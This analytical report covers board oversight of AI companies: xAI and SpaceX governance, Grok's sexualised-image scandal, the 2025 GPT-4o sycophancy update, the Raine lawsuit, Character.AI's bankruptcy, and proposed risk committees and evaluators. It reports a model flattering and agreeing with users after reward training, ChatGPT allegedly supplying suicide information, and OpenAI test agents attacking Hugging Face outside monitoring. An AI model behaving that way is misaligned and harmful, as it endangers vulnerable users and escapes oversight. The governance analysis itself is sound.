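xAI's original purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on the company's public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's equivalent law, which requires no outside assessor.

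xAI's status as a public benefit corporation lasted little more than a year. The company gave it up without an announcement, and the public learned of the change in 2025 from records at Nevada's secretary of state (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was pending at the time. The timing is embarrassing for him, but the cases differ because xAI had taken no charitable donations and owed its purpose only to its shareholders. The episode is better evidence that the legal form does not stop an owner who controls the votes from adopting a public purpose while the company is recruiting and dropping it once it becomes inconvenient.

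Musk already controlled the companies on both sides of each purchase, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges in explaining its accounts. SpaceX's other shareholders therefore depended on its directors to ask whether xAI was worth the price. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that the listing documents omitted the departure of xAI co-founders after the February deal. It thought the departures should have prompted a reassessment of the value of xAI's assets (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026)).

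### A chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each in its June initial public offering (SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026)). The sale raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). The public holds Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk holds 91.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

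SpaceX's amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, puts Musk's voting power after the listing at 82.4%, or 84.4% counting options he could soon exercise. He can already vote 1.3 billion restricted shares that he has not earned, which carry about a fifth of all votes. He keeps a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Without any of the restricted shares, he would still have about 78% of the vote.

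SpaceX's charter gives the Class B shares three further powers:

- They elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which was five of the eight directors at the listing.
- Their holders can remove those five at any time, without a reason, a meeting or notice.
- Only they can remove Musk as a director, as chair or as chief executive.

The strongest power most boards have is dismissing the chief executive, but SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. They can vote against his plans, but he can replace all of them the same day by signing a document. Meta's directors have more power, at least formally, because they could dismiss Zuckerberg, who would then have to win his job back.

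As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that insiders held a majority of board seats at only 3% to 4% of companies in a broad American index. SpaceX's board nonetheless classed five of its eight directors as independent, and soon added a ninth director, Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026)).

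| Director | Classed as independent | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | No | Chief executive and chair |
| Gwynne Shotwell | No | SpaceX's president |
| Antonio Gracias | No | Runs Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI |
| Donald Harrison | Yes | Senior executive at Google |
| Luke Nosek | Yes | Co-founded PayPal; former DeepMind director |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Yes | Director of Tesla, which Musk runs |
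| Randy Glein | Yes | Venture capital investor |
| Steve Jurvetson | Yes | Former Tesla director |
| Roelof Botha | Yes | PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it |

Two of these ties matter for AI in particular. xAI's three leases with Valor commit it to pay a total of $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or a subsidiary guarantees the payments. Gracias would therefore have a financial interest in any decision to scale back xAI's computing. He also sits on the committee that nominates directors, for which SpaceX claims the controlled-company exemption in its *Compensation and Nominating Committee Charter* (2026). Harrison works for Google, whose AI competes directly with Grok. The board considered Google's dealings with SpaceX and still classed him as independent, as Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX’s board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* notes. He may be the director least likely to defer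 to Musk, but Musk's staff are limited in what they can tell a competitor's employee about Grok.

None of the nine made a career in AI research. Nosek probably comes closest to having overseen a frontier laboratory, because he sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it.

SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter* (2026) makes the audit committee responsible for reviewing how the company assesses and manages risk, including risks from artificial intelligence. The committee can hire outside experts at the company's expense, but the charter does not give it the power to halt a release. The committee must meet at least four times a year and is also responsible for the accounts, the auditors, legal compliance, cybersecurity, employee complaints and deals with insiders such as the Valor leases.

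### What it costs to sue in Texas

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 (Fortune (2026)). The next year a Texas law, Senate Bill 29, let companies bar derivative suits by anyone holding less than a set share of the stock, up to 3% (Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026)). SpaceX set its threshold at 3%. In Delaware, a shareholder can bring an ordinary derivative suit with a single share. Delaware's 2% rule applies only to suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty.

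SpaceX had about 13.08 billion shares after the offering, so 3% is 392 million shares. At $135 each they cost $53 billion. (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* gives $37 billion, using the earlier valuation of $1.25 trillion.)

Apart from Musk, the filing lists only Gracias as having a stake that large, with his funds together holding about 3.8%. Both men are SpaceX directors, so the two shareholders best placed to sue the directors would be suing a group they belong to. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who head three large public pension systems in New York and California, cite analysts who think such thresholds effectively eliminate derivative suits. In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas enforced one, dismissing a suit over Southwest Airlines' decision to end free checked bags because the plaintiff held 100 shares and the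 airline had adopted the 3% rule (The New Record's *No Country for Small Shareholders*).

According to *No Votes, No Sales, No Suits*, a shareholder who reached the threshold would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The paper says that no court has interpreted this standard yet, but that a conflict of interest alone would probably not meet it. In Delaware, a conflict like Musk's when SpaceX bought xAI could have forced the defendants to prove that the terms were fair.

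SpaceX's bylaws also ban class actions and jury trials, and send disputes to a specialised Texas business court or, if another court refuses to transfer them there, to arbitration in Houston. To put a proposal to a shareholder vote, a shareholder must have held $1 million of stock (about 7,400 shares at the offering price) or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet that condition without soliciting him.

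Defenders of the Texas approach prefer rules that a company sets in advance to standards that a judge applies afterwards. Small shareholders sometimes sue mainly to earn their lawyers a fee, and SpaceX disclosed all of this before anyone paid $135. Before the listing, the pension funds had asked for changes including one vote per share or an expiry date for the extra votes, a separate chair and chief executive, and no forced arbitration (NYC Comptroller). SpaceX kept its structure and still sold $75 billion of stock. These points are a fair answer for investors who chose to buy, but a weaker one for savers whose index funds buy whatever is in the index. The rules may not all survive. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026), lawyers said that somebody will certainly challenge them, and that banning class actions could leave the company with an impractical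 number of separate arbitrations.

### The Grok images scandal

In January 2026, users of X got Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics said made the abuse a paid feature. Days later, as regulators in several countries opened investigations, xAI announced it would block edits that put real people into revealing clothes.

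There appears to be no public account of a board ordering either change, or of directors reviewing the tool before its release. xAI was then a private company that had dropped its public purpose, and Musk controlled it. If it had stayed a benefit corporation, an outside assessor would have had to consider the episode, though perhaps not until months later. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February, within weeks of the scandal, so SpaceX's directors became responsible for a product already under investigation.

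SpaceX's image and video system, Imagine, produced about 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026. If one in a million were abusive, that would be 10,000 a month. At that volume, correcting problems afterward is a poor safeguard. SpaceX's filing describes filters, automated detection, human review and age controls, and directors could reasonably ask for their error rates before a new version is released. The audit committee has had the authority to ask since June. If the error rates were too high and Musk wanted to go ahead anyway, the committee's members could object, resign or tell the public, but they could not stop him for long.

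### What a parent company provides, and what it hides

A rich parent company can cover the losses if its AI lab pauses work as a precaution. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Shutting all of it down for three months would have cost less than 1% of the $90 billion in cash that SpaceX expected to hold after listing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no separate business, such as rockets or search, to fund them through a long pause. DeepMind made large losses for years, and Google covered them, so DeepMind's founders didn't have to find new investors.

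The advantage is smaller at SpaceX than these figures suggest. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion its satellite internet business earned, and accounted for 61% of capital spending across the company's three businesses. Fortune (2026) calculated that SpaceX had already committed more than three quarters of the proceeds from its listing, partly to repay debts connected with xAI and X. A parent company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres needs revenue from them, much as an independent laboratory does.

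Large companies also have lawyers, auditors and compliance staff whom a start-up would take years to hire. Alphabet has long had such staff, but it agreed to track its compliance spending centrally only after a lawsuit. Experience with competition or securities law may not help much with a model that can evade a safety test, but the habit of keeping records and escalating problems probably does.

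The main drawback is that outsiders get less information. SpaceX's listing gave investors more than xAI disclosed as a private company, including separate figures for the AI business. For instance, 117 million of its 550 million monthly users used Grok's features in March 2026. But investors can't learn from revenue and spending figures who approved a release or what the tests found. They also can't buy or sell the AI business separately. Someone who trusts Google's search business but not its release decisions has to trade both together, so Alphabet's directors are unlikely to learn much from its share price about how well they oversee Google DeepMind.

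## ChatGPT and Character.AI: how boards oversee harm to users

Harmful conversations with a chatbot usually happen in private, sometimes over months, so directors can miss them more easily than Grok's abusive images, which other people could see. Families have sued OpenAI and a much smaller company, Character.AI, over the deaths of teenagers who confided in their chatbots. OpenAI's board had a safety committee and plenty of money, while Character.AI's had little money and no publicly known safety committee. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much money and a safety committee help.

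### A fraction of a percent of a billion people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million people. The table applies OpenAI's rates to the user bases of a start-up and of ChatGPT today.

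| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Start-up with 50,000 users | ChatGPT, October 2025 | ChatGPT, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 75 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 35 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 75 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the rates have not changed. Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

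These figures cover users who may be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many such users, and some of them probably get help from it. OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the totals a lot, and that its detection system flags some people who are not at risk.

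Directors would learn more from the rate at which ChatGPT answers such people badly, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not say how many there had been before. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the new model gave satisfactory answers 91% of the time, up from 77%. Because the test was hard, its 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But if only 1% of the 1.8 million got a bad answer, that would be 18,000 people a week. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any failure rate that reaches a board will depend partly on who did the grading.

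### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" (OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). At the rate OpenAI measured six months later, about 750,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

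The fault came from training. During training, reward signals score a model's answers, and the model shifts towards the kinds of answer that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

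In its account, OpenAI wrote only "we decided", without naming the person or group who made that choice. It didn't mention the board or the Safety and Security Committee, which had been able to delay launches since the previous September. The committee may never have had reason to step in. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, its Preparedness Framework didn't cover flattery, and staff treated personality changes as a question of quality. Yet flattery broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025).

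The update was also routine: OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Part-time directors can't examine every update, but they can decide which kinds of problem must stop a launch and whether an expert's doubts count when the metrics look good. Nobody seems to have decided either question for flattery before April 2025.

OpenAI staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to let problems of personality, deception and reliability block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also added tests for flattery and promised to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but they all concern managers and staff, and OpenAI did not announce any new report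 to directors.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. By his parents' count, OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation.

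The Raines trace this to decisions by management. They allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI had also rewritten its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour:

| Date | Rule on suicide and self-harm |
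| --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for such content |
| May 2024 | Offer support and crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Take "extra care"; self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that a rule to keep talking contradicts the guidance's other rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. A good crisis counsellor can follow both rules by staying on the line while refusing to discuss methods, and a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. But a model may not be able to keep doing both for months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites OpenAI's later test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions and 73.5%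 when they held longer conversations. A director without technical training could have asked whether the tests resembled the way people used the product.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for Adam's death. In a statement quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, it says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis hotlines and people he trusted. Both this and the Raines' count of flagged messages could be true. A jury would have to decide whether repeated referrals were enough once the system had so many signs that they weren't working.

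No public account appears to exist of what OpenAI's directors knew about these risks. The Raines sued the nonprofit, two of its subsidiaries, unnamed employees and investors, and Altman, the only director they named. OpenAI launched GPT-4o about two weeks before it created the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee could not have reviewed the launch. The February 2025 rule change is a better test of board oversight, because by then the committee could delay a release. OpenAI has not said whether anyone showed the committee the change.

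If the families suing OpenAI obtain board papers, the public may eventually learn whether reports of user harm went any higher than management. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against the company, including the Raines', so that the families could share evidence (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

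A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan. Under the plan, OpenAI would send conversations showing acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, and let people name trusted contacts (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18 to apply stricter settings to them. It also recruited clinicians, more than 170 of whom helped write and grade model answers.

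In October 2025 OpenAI created an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight specialists in subjects such as child development and mental health. The council advises the company, which remains responsible for its decisions. Its members can tell managers things that the directors, mostly business executives, wouldn't know. But the council can't delay a launch, and OpenAI has not said that its advice must go to the board when managers reject it. Sending rejected advice to the Safety and Security Committee would take almost no effort and would give directors a source of information besides management.

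### Character.AI

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users chat with invented characters, many modelled on fictional or famous people. In 2023, the venture capital firm a16z led a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

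In August 2024 Google struck a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI (Siegler, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, 2026). Google hired both founders and licensed the technology, and the investors sold their shares. Founders and investors normally fill most of a start-up's board seats, but both groups had now been paid and had little reason to stay involved. Little is publicly known about who sat on the board afterwards.

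Two months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, and more families later sued. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents, but it waited until October 2025 to announce that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with several families (Fortune, 2026). The same week, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*).

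The business was failing too. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes these figures from Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, which got them from the chief executive's court declaration. In September Disney hired the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and 66 of the 86 staff went there, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It partly blamed legal costs but, as Koebler notes, said the business would have been unsustainable without them.

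Directors of a bankrupt company usually stay in place under a court's supervision, but their main task becomes getting creditors the best price for its assets, including users' conversations. Character.AI's banker approached 28 potential buyers before the bankruptcy filing, got one unusable offer, and partly blamed litigation and regulation (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). In November, the company Smirks and Pangs agreed to pay $10 million if the court let it take over the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

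Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to stop Character.AI's sale of chat histories, which include children's conversations about self-harm (IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026)). In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the auction with more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. User data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Users had no representative on the board to ask for that exception, which probably resulted from the states' objection.

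### What the smaller board lacked

| What a board needs in order to act on user harm | Character.AI | OpenAI in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A group of directors responsible for safety | None publicly known | Safety and Security Committee |
| Power to stop a product | The ordinary power of any board | The committee could delay a launch |
| Money to absorb lost sales | Losses of $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026 | Up to $40 billion of new investment, announced weeks earlier |
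| A rule that sends reports of distressed users to directors | None publicly known | None publicly known |

OpenAI had the first three, and Character.AI had at most one. The rule in the last row probably mattered most in both companies' worst failures, because a committee that can halt a launch can do little about a danger that staff haven't classified as a safety problem. Neither company is known to have had such a rule.

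Money explains only part of the difference in how the two companies handled harm to users. Anand said in 2025 that under-18s made up less than a tenth of Character.AI's users. That figure relied largely on the ages users reported, but if it was roughly right, a more determined board could have barred teenagers from open-ended chats a year earlier without losing most of the company's business. OpenAI's resources did help it respond to harm after the Raines sued, because it could hire clinicians, retrain models and build age checks within months. There is less sign that OpenAI was better at noticing harm.

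### What courts expect of directors

Directors' oversight duty comes from a 1996 Delaware case, *In re Caremark*. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after federal charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system. He also wrote that this kind of claim is possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

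Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006 and required plaintiffs to show bad faith, as they still must. For more than a decade afterwards, judges dismissed early nearly all claims that directors had breached it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) changed that. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people, and the company, which made only ice cream, had to recall all its products. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes, which a shareholder obtained, recorded no regular discussion of food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that these showed what managers did rather than directors, and that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. It let the case proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

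The Boeing case of 2021 applied this to a far larger company. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject, and relied on management to decide what to report. Directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

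Neither court found after a trial that the directors had acted in bad faith. Meta's privacy case was the first claim of this kind to reach trial, and it ended in a settlement. Boards can still learn from the rulings what judges look for: someone on the board responsible for the main danger, a regular place for it on the agenda, a rule about what managers must report, and minutes that record the discussion.

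### Whether user safety is central to an AI company

OpenAI, like Blue Bell, depends heavily on one product that people use directly, and Character.AI depended even more on its chatbot. OpenAI would also have trouble calling safety a side issue, since its charter requires directors to put the mission above shareholders' interests on safety and security questions. Chatbots are one product among many at Alphabet and Meta, but Boeing also sold many products, and the judge in its case still treated the safety of its passenger aircraft as essential.

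Delaware judges mostly use directors' oversight duty to make sure companies obey the law, not to review how they handle business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company, but found that the shareholders hadn't shown that it broke any law or that directors acted in bad faith. When GPT-4o came out, hardly any law covered what a chatbot company had to do about suicidal users. OpenAI's directors could therefore have argued that harm to those users was a business risk, like the risk of hacking at SolarWinds.

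That argument has weakened since January 2026, when a California law began requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The law also lets injured users sue. Its definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the chatbot can meet a person's social needs, so it plainly covers Character.AI and quite possibly ChatGPT. Directors who knew their company was ignoring this law would be in a position much more like that of Blue Bell's directors.

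User safety therefore seems central enough to trigger the duty at OpenAI, but proving a breach would be difficult. Because OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, it is hard to argue that directors set up no system at all, so shareholders would have to show that directors deliberately ignored warnings. The 33 lawsuits and OpenAI's own figures are warnings, but OpenAI responded with new protections, and a judge won't find bad faith merely because those protections could have been better. A shareholder would have a stronger case if the minutes showed that the committee discussed cyberattacks every month but never discussed distressed users.

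Character.AI's directors might be more exposed to liability if the board had no reporting system, but the company's bankruptcy changes who can sue them. A claim that they harmed the company belongs to the bankrupt company, for the benefit of its creditors, and could be sold. Any family still owed money would be one of more than 200 creditors.

### A European duty that depends on the number of users

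The European Union's Digital Services Act sets duties for boards according to how many people use a service. The threshold for stricter rules is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once the European Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large", the company has four months to comply. It must assess risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, among others, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit.

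Article 41 applies to the "management body", which for most companies means the board. It must:

- approve the company's policies for managing these risks and review them at least once a year
- give enough time and resources to managing them
- oversee a compliance department that is independent of the business
- let the head of that department report to it directly, and approve any decision to remove that person

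Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI is known to have had a reporting line for distressed users like the last one described. The Commission can enforce these rules without proving bad faith, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company pays the fine rather than its directors.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. The rules apply only once the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still assessing ChatGPT. The law covers search engines and platforms where users share material publicly. A chatbot that writes private answers doesn't clearly fit either category, so the Commission might designate only the search feature, which would leave out many of the conversations in the Raines' complaint. X is already a designated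 platform, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it.

Another weakness of the rule is that American technology companies generally serve Europe through an Irish subsidiary, to which the Commission addresses its decisions. The subsidiary's directors might approve every policy while the people who control the product are in San Francisco. Still, a threshold based on users suits this problem better than one based on company value, because a company worth very little can have a great many teenage users, as Character.AI did.

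### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

American law has no equivalent threshold, but the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies of any size for unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children. The orders were for a study, but the agency can use what it learns to bring cases.

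In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the investigation could be costly and force changes in how it designs its models.

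Investigators can use subpoenas to obtain information that the companies leave out of their own accounts. If staff warned managers about chatbots flattering users or about long conversations, investigators can ask for those messages and for whatever the board received. If the agency finds a violation, it can also negotiate an order that changes the board, as it did when it required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee. A similar order could require OpenAI's managers to report serious user harm directly to named directors on a fixed schedule, with an outside assessor checking the figures.

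## Proposed designs: risk committees, internal audit and outside evaluators

Most of the directors described so far learn about risk from the managers they oversee. Researchers have proposed several ways, mostly borrowed from banking, to give boards other sources of information. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these proposals into law or official guidance. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

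### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, called lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The people who build a product manage its risks from day to day, specialists set limits and challenge the builders, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The table shows what each line might have done about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

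| Line | Staff | Answers to | What it might have done at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Teams that train and test models | Managers | Stopped the test on 27 June, when staff linked suspicious activity to it |
| Second | Risk specialists under a chief risk officer | The chief executive and the board's risk committee | Refused to let the tests begin until the monitoring system covered them |
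| Third | Internal auditors | The board | Found out earlier that monitoring did not cover some tests, and told the directors |

A chief risk officer adds little if the chief executive can quietly overrule or dismiss them. In stronger versions of the design, the company needs the risk committee's consent to hire or dismiss the officer, who also meets the committee without other managers present. If the risk officer and the head of product disagree about a launch, the chief executive can still side with the head of product, but the risk officer will tell the committee.

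Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Internal auditors test the company rather than the model, which is what evaluators usually test. At OpenAI, for instance, an auditor could tell the Safety and Security Committee how many of the last 100 serious alerts about models' behaviour were handled by staff within the 30-minute limit. The auditor would not need to judge how dangerous the model was, and a director without technical training could understand the result.

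Schuett accepts that auditors may overlook the same dangers as everybody else, slow down useful work or grow too close to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the practical trade-offs. Auditors can give better assurance if they see more technical information, but sharing it with them increases the risk of a leak. Hiring an outside firm makes the audit more independent but also increases that risk. Frequent audits keep up with new models but take up researchers' time. The paper leaves for future research how to divide work among auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and boards.

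Internal audit of AI safety has little track record yet. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are listed, does not. Companies mostly use internal auditors to check accounts and financial controls. None of the five frontier companies appears to have published a mandate for internal auditors to check AI safety and report the results to directors. Boards have been quicker to create committees, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have done.

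A committee also needs its own staff, since part-time directors can't read hundreds of pages of test results every month. Ten researchers at $2 million a year would cost $20 million annually, a little over 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because people with the right skills can earn far more in equity by building models, and giving committee staff equity would weaken their independence.

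Employees also need a safe way to report dangers. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements under which they could have lost vested equity for criticising the company. Removing that threat helps, but a working channel would also let people report anonymously to a director whom the manager in question can't instruct. It would have to be open to engineers as well as safety staff, because engineers are often the ones who notice that a monitor is switched off.

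### The banking precedent

American law requires a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk committee on its board and a chief risk officer. An independent director must chair the committee, at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, and the committee must meet at least quarterly. The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive. Congress created the committee requirement in 2010, after the financial crisis, for listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets. It raised the threshold in 2018 to spare smaller banks the cost.

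Government examiners also work inside the largest banks year-round. They can demand documents, and their agencies can fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to fix a problem. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and risk management, and lifted the limit in 2025.

Like a bank, an AI company knows its own risks better than outsiders do, and its failure can hurt people who never owned its shares. Neither can safely publish everything, because depositors might start a run on a bank if all its weaknesses were public, and hackers could use a full account of a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk of full disclosure as a reason to let outsiders see confidential information and publish their conclusions about it.

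The comparison with banks is weaker on measurement. Examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, and although the capital figure is imperfect, everybody calculates it in roughly the same way. No such figure exists for a model's danger. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A bank's risk committee can set a limit and ask each quarter whether the bank has exceeded it. Directors of an AI company would first have to decide what to measure, and the people best able to advise them work for management.

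No regulator has powers over AI companies like those bank regulators have over banks. California can fine an AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but that law gives the state no standing power to cap the company's growth or remove its managers. Banks take examiners' advice seriously partly because they know that ignoring it may lead to such measures.

Even with these powers, bank supervision sometimes fails. Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Its directors had a risk committee and plenty of warnings, so an AI company should not expect too much from a risk committee alone.

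### METR's six people at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, citing banking as a precedent. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other companies, and announced on 15 October that it had started with METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models.

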